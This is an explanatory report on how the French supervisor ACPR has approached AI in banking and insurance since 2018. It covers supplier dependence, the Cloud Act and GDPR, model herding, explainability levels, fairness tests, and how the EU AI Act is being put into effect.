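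The incident figures confirm that suppliers matter, although they do not separate AI from other technology. *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026) reports that the first annual report under DORA attributed a third of IT failures to outside companies. The French share of 60% is higher partly because it counts incidents that involved a supplier, whether or not the supplier caused them.

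### American law and European data

Dependence on American suppliers also raised a legal problem. The US Cloud Act of 23 March 2018 allows the American authorities to obtain data that American cloud companies hold. But under Article 48 of the GDPR, an order from a foreign court or authority to hand over personal data can be recognised or enforced only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance.

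If a French bank keeps customer records with an American company, an American court might order the company to produce them. Storing the records in France would not necessarily prevent this, because the Cloud Act applies to data under the company's control wherever they are. The company could then have to violate either the American order or European law.

Fliche and Yang wrote that the two laws seemed to conflict directly. They quoted Article 48 of the GDPR without its closing words, which preserve the regulation's other grounds for transferring data abroad. Under those grounds, a transfer may occasionally be lawful without a treaty. The conflict is real but narrower than the paper implies. DORA, which deals with resilience, does not settle it.

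### Similar models and calm training data

High-frequency trading had raised worries about financial stability since the early 2000s. Fliche and Yang thought machine learning revived these worries because its behaviour is hard to predict. They identified three ways machine learning might make a crisis worse.

Trading programs built on similar variables tend to arrive at the same strategy. If many of them sell at once, the price falls, which may trigger more selling. Similar programs are also easier to attack, since a criminal who can manipulate one can manipulate the rest. Many algorithms were trained on data from normal times, so nobody knows how they will behave in a crisis, when the relationships between prices may change. Lending algorithms have the same weakness, and one that misjudges borrowers could damage banks or the bond market.

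International bodies have discussed the first and third of these themes in broader terms. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, named dependence on outside suppliers, correlated markets and weak control of models among the vulnerabilities that AI creates. The economist Leonardo Gambacorta listed "model herding" and market concentration in a 2025 presentation.

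The European Central Bank (ECB) has become more definite about the risk of depending on a few suppliers. In May 2024 it warned of herding and of too much reliance on a few suppliers, but said that European financial firms were still in the early stages of adopting AI (Cyprus Mail, *AI's use in finance may need new rules, ECB says*, 2024). It thought new rules might be needed if the existing ones proved inadequate. The foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November, states that heavy reliance on a few outside suppliers is already adding to operational risk.

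The same issue contains Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry and the real economy* (2026), a study of AI in banks, investment funds and other businesses. The study found that firms using the same technology could share risks even if they used it for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). This goes further than the 2018 paper's point about trading programs. If one bank used a model to detect fraud and another used it to score borrowers, a fault in the model or an outage at the supplier could affect both.

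The study called for stronger oversight of critical suppliers and better data on how firms use AI. Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA* reported that the ECB also advised firms to map their dependence on AI and cloud companies and to arrange fallbacks with several suppliers and in several regions. These warnings support the 2018 analysis of how trouble could spread, but they do not show that AI has already caused a financial crisis. The ECB's call for better data suggests that little can yet be measured.

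### Pooling against money laundering

Some members of the task force wanted firms to share more of their technology, at least for fighting money laundering. They argued that if some firms improved faster than others, laundering would move to the weaker firms without decreasing. Suppose nine banks improve their systems to catch 90% of suspicious transfers, while a tenth still catches 30%. A launderer who can choose will use the tenth, so the improvements at the other nine may achieve very little.

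They therefore suggested that firms work together on the algorithms and share arrangements for updating them and reviewing incidents, data and false alarms. The firms would also have to keep the detection rules secret, because criminals who knew the rules could avoid them.

Fliche and Yang saw benefits in firms sharing algorithms, but also a conflict with how supervisors assign responsibility. Current rules make each firm solely responsible for its choices about risk. A bank that uses a common algorithm gives up some of that choice, and after a failure it could blame the group of firms that shares the algorithm. Fliche and Yang wanted supervisors to define more precisely when common standards serve the public interest and when each firm must take responsibility for its own choices.

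Pooling also brings back the danger of similar models, because a launderer who finds a way past a shared algorithm can get past it at every bank that uses it. Firms could limit this risk by sharing testing methods and data on known cases while keeping different detection models, though the smallest firms, which need the most help, may not be able to build their own.

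## The 2019 consultation and what the ACPR did next

The consultation on the 2018 paper closed at the end of February 2019. It drew 36 written responses to its 19 questions. The respondents were banks, insurers, fintechs, French and international trade bodies, technology suppliers, consultancies and foreign central banks. The hub also discussed the paper with more than twenty parties, including suppliers and researchers, and the task force kept meeting until March. In June 2019 the ACPR published a summary of the answers with its own replies.

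The summary gives the number of responses in English (five) but describes support for a view only with words such as "most", "some" or "very few". A reader cannot tell whether "most" means 19 respondents or 35, or whether banks disagreed with the companies that sell them software. The list of respondents mentions no consumer groups.

### Definitions, bias and obstacles

Some respondents fully accepted the paper's definition of AI and others rejected it outright. They disagreed about how autonomous a program must be, whether robotic process automation counts as AI, and whether to require a capacity to learn. The ACPR took the disagreement as proof that the term has no fixed meaning. It kept the capacity to learn as its criterion because this helped to identify the problems for supervisors.

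Respondents agreed much more about bias. They broadly shared the paper's analysis and stressed that the algorithm matters as much as the data. A very small number thought bias unimportant as long as the technology helped firms score customers and assess risks better. The ACPR called this view "partial and risky over the medium term". The earlier example of lending in two départements supports that judgement.

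Respondents also accepted the analysis of cyber risk, and some suggested workshops where firms and supervisors could share information. Many wanted the ACPR to distinguish between public, private and mixed cloud services, which it agreed to do in later work.

The ACPR had set up the task force partly to find out which rules were holding firms back. Few respondents to the consultation commented on this, and none described an actual case. The only regulation they named was the GDPR, which the ACPR does not enforce. Their comments suggested that the technology was not yet mature enough for specific rules to hinder it.

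### Two camps on explainability

Respondents disagreed about whether firms could explain machine learning, even when discussing the same kind of algorithm for the same use. Some wanted to develop methods of explanation. Others thought that nobody could put these algorithms into ordinary language, and that firms should instead educate the people concerned and show that the results were statistically better than those of older tools.

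Better results would be a reasonable answer for a program that sorts email, but they are less useful to someone refused a loan, because a model can make fewer mistakes overall and still be wrong about that person. If the law requires the firm to give a reason, a statistic about other customers does not count as one.

The ACPR had asked for the most useful definition of explainability, and nobody tried to give one. It acknowledged that the task was hard, because "explain" can have a statistical or an everyday meaning and the need varies from case to case. Respondents did name some methods, of which two have become standard:

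- LIME makes many small changes to one case, records how the model's answer changes, and fits a simple formula that imitates the model only for cases close to that one.
- SHAP divides the difference between the model's estimate and a reference estimate among the variables, giving each variable its average effect over every order in which they could change.

In the previous section's example of a refused loan, lower debts cut the applicant's estimated risk by four points if the bank changed them before her time in the job, and by three if it changed them after. SHAP by convention takes the average, so it attributes 3.5 of the five points that the two changes remove together to her debts and 1.5 to her short time in the job. This split does not show that lower debts alone would have got her the loan, which is probably what she most wants to know.

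### People, controls and pooling

The consultation asked how people change their behaviour when they work with an algorithm, but respondents mostly wrote about jobs. The ACPR admitted that its wording had probably been unclear, and explained that it had been thinking of staff who follow an algorithm's mistake because contradicting the algorithm feels riskier. Few firms seemed to have explored the subject, so the consultation neither supported nor weakened the 2018 paper's argument about human review.

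Foreign respondents misunderstood the question about handing internal controls to algorithms, probably because it used the French terms for three levels of control. Among the others, some thought algorithms could take over every level, some thought they never would, and some would allow them at levels 1 and 2 but keep people for the independent audit at level 3. Many thought people were still indispensable.

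Some respondents liked pooling because it would help firms that could not afford to develop AI alone, but they did not say how it would work. Others called the idea premature and thought firms were unlikely to agree on sharing. The few who discussed the market saw an oligopoly of suppliers as an enormous risk to the financial system.

### Guidance without new rules

Most respondents opposed new regulation. They were open to a text of recommendations, or to more precise wording in existing rules where AI made a difference, but were very vague about which points needed clarifying. They preferred that the ACPR work with universities, follow the market, hire or train AI specialists and set up audit tests. When asked where guidance was most urgent, they named broad areas such as customer advice, compliance, financial crime and marketing.

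A year later the ACPR wrote that the consultation had shown that firms were particularly eager for guidance. This is consistent with the summary if firms wanted advice without new obligations but had too little experience to know what to ask.

Some respondents also requested a "sandbox", a scheme that lets firms test new services under supervision, in some countries with exemptions from the rules. The ACPR replied that the idea went well beyond the scope of a paper on AI and that the word covered very different schemes abroad. It thought that applying the existing rules in proportion to a firm's size and risks was enough for now. It was willing to experiment as long as firms needed no exemptions, and gave its new workshops on AI as an example.

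### The workshops of 2019

The workshops had begun in March 2019, before the summary came out. In each, a few volunteer firms presented their algorithms to the hub. In the main workshops, data scientists from both sides also went through the source code and the models. *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Dupont, Fliche and Yang, 2020) describes the work and draws general principles from it.

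The AML-CFT workshops studied programs that work alongside banks' existing fixed rules to raise alerts about transactions. These alerts went directly to level 2 compliance staff. Dupont and colleagues considered the efficiency gain proven, but thought firms had to rethink how they governed suspicious transaction reports and asset freezes, where people must still intervene.

The workshops on internal models focused on credit scoring, because a bank can use the same scores to decide on loans and to sort borrowers into the risk classes that determine how much capital it must hold. The participants were a banking group that built its own scoring models and a consultancy whose software combined machine learning with written rules to estimate the probability of default.

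On customer protection, the hub examined a model that pre-filled home insurance quotes. The insurer had to inform customers properly and offer them a policy that matched their stated needs. A model trained to maximise sales could easily violate the second duty, and Dupont and colleagues warned against judging such a model by its revenue.

This evidence covers less than the 2018 paper's but is more detailed, because the ACPR's staff looked at working systems. It probably makes the industry look better than it is, since firms choose what to volunteer. Even so, the hub found that firms were at an early stage in detecting and correcting bias, and tended to neglect the risk of reinforcing existing biases. Respondents to the consultation had broadly agreed that bias mattered, but this had not yet led to much testing.

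### Four criteria and four levels of explanation

Dupont and colleagues proposed to judge an algorithm by four criteria:

- **Data management** covers the quality and documentation of the data, compliance with the law, and fairness.
- **Performance** means accuracy, and also success in the business task, by measures that do not conflict with the rules.
- **Stability** means that the algorithm keeps working as the world changes, copes with new data and remains traceable when the firm retrains it.
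- **Explainability** depends on who needs the explanation and what could go wrong.

A firm usually cannot maximise all four. For instance, a more complex model may predict defaults better but be harder to explain. On stability, Dupont and colleagues recommended that firms archive every version of a model they put into use, which answered a question the 2018 paper had left open.

They then divided explanations into four levels. At level 1, "observation", the firm says what the algorithm is for and outlines how it works. Level 2, "justification", gives the reasons for a result. Level 3, "approximation", uses methods such as LIME and SHAP and a study of the model's structure to work out how the algorithm behaves. At level 4, "replication", a specialist checks every line of code, all the data and the model's parameters to prove that the algorithm works correctly.

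These levels have nothing to do with the three levels of internal control. They describe the explanation, not the algorithm, so a firm can explain one simple model in full to an auditor and in a sentence to a customer. Dupont and colleagues suggested the following levels, and put them to a second consultation:

| Use of AI | Suggested level of explanation |
|---|---|
| Proposing compensation to a policyholder | Customer 1, internal control 2, auditor 3 |
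| Filling in an insurance quote | Customer 2, internal control or audit 3 |
| Calculating a solvency margin | Governing bodies 2, validation team 4 |
| Raising alerts for the freezing of assets | Compliance analyst 1, internal control 2, auditor 3 |

The ACPR answered the question that respondents had left open in 2019 by having the level of explanation chosen for each audience and risk, rather than setting a single definition of explainability. This also made the dispute between the two camps less important, because a firm that cannot fully explain a model to a customer may still be able to give her the main reason for its decision.

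The scheme has weaknesses. The ACPR acknowledged that a single scale oversimplifies the quality of an explanation. None of the examples involves a person refused a loan, although credit scoring was a workshop subject. For a policyholder offered compensation, the ACPR lists only an operational risk, an unsatisfied customer, so level 1 is enough. She would learn roughly how the program works but not why it offered her €2,000 instead of €3,000. If the choice of level reflected the possible harm to her and not just the insurer's risk, she would presumably be entitled to level 2.

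In 2021 the ACPR held the Tech Sprint, a contest on explaining credit models. According to *Encadrement et surveillance de l’IA dans le secteur financier* (2026), its slides from an industry meeting on 1 July 2026, the ACPR concluded from this and its other work that people too often treated explainability as purely technical and forgot the audience, and that explanations can mislead.

At the same meeting, Jean-Michel Loubes, of the French computer science institute Inria, warned that the reasoning displayed by large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, tends to be a justification after the fact and not the real grounds for the answer. This is a problem for one of the methods Dupont and colleagues had suggested for level 2, training a model to produce its own explanations.

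### What the AI Act covers

Most respondents in 2019 had not wanted new rules, but the European Union adopted the AI Act in 2024. The act classes two uses of AI in finance as high-risk: assessing individuals' creditworthiness, and assessing risks and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. In a September 2026 speech, *Intelligence artificielle : les nouvelles frontières du risque*, Beau listed the main requirements, which cover governance, data quality, fairness, transparency and human oversight.

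Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, as the ACPR presented them in July, only a system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk. Having an employee approve each decision does not take a lender's system out of that category. For this purpose, the guidelines count insurance for borrowers as life insurance, but not life insurance sold as an investment.

The draft excludes programs used only to set a loan's interest rate, programs whose main purpose is to detect fraud, and internal models used only to calculate capital. The interest-rate exclusion looks hard to defend, since a lender can turn borrowers away by quoting a rate they cannot afford. In life and health insurance, by contrast, pricing is explicitly high-risk.

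The argument over the definition of AI has also returned, this time with legal consequences. Many credit scores use logistic regression, a long-established statistical method that converts a weighted sum of variables into a probability. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines are ambiguous about whether this is AI. The European banking and insurance authorities and the ECB tried and failed to have the AI Act amended to settle the point, then sought a change through the high-risk guidelines. For now, a bank that uses a conventional score cannot be sure whether the high-risk rules apply.

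### The new timetable

The high-risk rules for these uses were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay that would depend on when technical standards were ready. Parliament and the member states agreed on fixed dates instead, and the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027. The amending law, *Règlement (UE) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared on 24 July 2026. It attributes the heavier than expected burden on companies to delays in the standards and in setting up national authorities. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, which matters for chatbots, still applies from 2 August 2026.

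The amendment is also relevant to a difficulty in the 2018 paper, that a firm may need sensitive data to check whether its model discriminates. The AI Act already allowed suppliers of high-risk systems to process special categories of personal data, such as ethnic origin or health, to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends this permission to firms that use such systems, and to other AI systems and models, but only where strictly necessary.

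The idea of a regulatory sandbox has also returned. The AI Act requires every member state to have at least one for AI. The amended deadline is 2 August 2027.

### How the ACPR plans to inspect algorithms

The ACPR told firms in July 2026 that its authority over AI came from two sources. The AI Act gives it a coherent set of rules, but only for a few uses, and these are not where firms use AI most. Banking and insurance law covers any AI system that could threaten a firm's soundness, its customers or its defences against money laundering, but the ACPR said it did not yet use its existing powers under these laws. So more than seven years after the 2018 paper, its work on algorithms still consisted mainly of studies and discussion.

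The ACPR now plans to collect information from firms, rate the risks and decide which systems to examine first. It is also developing an audit method with four priorities: performance and robustness, explainability, fairness, and cybersecurity and privacy. Fairness, which the 2020 scheme treated as part of data management, is now a separate priority. Two public bodies with technical staff, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI and the digital regulation centre PEReN, are to help. Olivier Fliche, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, now directs the department responsible for innovation, data and technology risk.

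The ACPR published a discussion paper on fairness on the day of the meeting. The paper distinguishes three ideas that people often confuse. A disparity is any systematic difference between groups, a bias is a disparity that departs from a relevant standard, and discrimination is a bias that is unacceptable given the harm and the law. Lenders and insurers can therefore keep sorting customers by risk, but they must be able to state the standard they apply.

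The slides also give evidence for the 2018 paper's warning about combinations of variables. In one car insurance dataset, 8.94% of men and 8.20% of women made a claim. A logistic regression that did not use gender predicted clearly different rates for the two groups with only two variables, and with ten it almost reconstructed gender. This matters because EU law has prohibited insurers from charging men and women different prices since a 2011 court ruling.

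To measure fairness between groups, the ACPR describes three tests. For loans, they ask for:

- the same share of applicants approved in each group ("independence");
- the same error rates in each group, so that reliable borrowers have the same chance of approval ("separation");
- the same share of approved borrowers who repay in each group ("sufficiency").

A lender generally cannot pass all of these tests. Suppose 90 of 100 applicants in one group would repay, and 75 of 100 in another. In both groups, the lender's model approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not, so it passes the separation test. It approves 74 people in the first group (72 who would repay and two who would not) but only 65 in the second (60 and five), so it fails the independence test. About 97% of approved borrowers repay in the first group and 92% in the second, so it also fails the sufficiency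 test.

The ACPR wants firms to justify their choice of fairness test by the law, the data and the errors that would do most harm. It does not prescribe one test for every case or set a universal threshold. This approach is more useful to a supervisor than the 2018 paper was, but two lenders could treat the same applicants differently and both have a defensible reason. The consultation on the fairness paper ran until 30 September 2026, and the ACPR promised a summary by the end of the year. A paper on explainability is due in late 2026 or early 2027.

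### A supervisor not yet designated

Beau said in September 2026 that the ACPR would supervise the high-risk financial systems from December 2027, although French law had not yet given it that job. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities, but the finance ministry didn't publish its draft list of 17 until September 2025. A draft of a wider bill adapting French law to EU law included clauses on designation, but the government withdrew them before the bill went to Parliament that November, according to *EU AI Act Implementation*, an article on AI-Regulation.com.

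The ACPR's slides of July 2026 nevertheless state that the bill proposed its designation and that Parliament still had to approve it. The clauses may have returned while Parliament was examining the bill. Either way, the bill did not pass in time. On 25 November 2026 the economy minister presented a similar bill, according to the Élysée's *Compte rendu du Conseil des ministres du 25 novembre 2026* (2026). It has 52 articles and covers the AI Act among many subjects, and actuEL DJ's *Un nouveau Dadue, au contenu riche et à l’avenir incertain* (2026) reported on 3 December that Parliament had still not adopted the earlier bill.

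The ACPR is therefore preparing for a role that it expects but does not formally have. Parliament has about a year to assign that role before the high-risk rules apply. The ACPR's powers under banking and insurance law do not depend on either bill.
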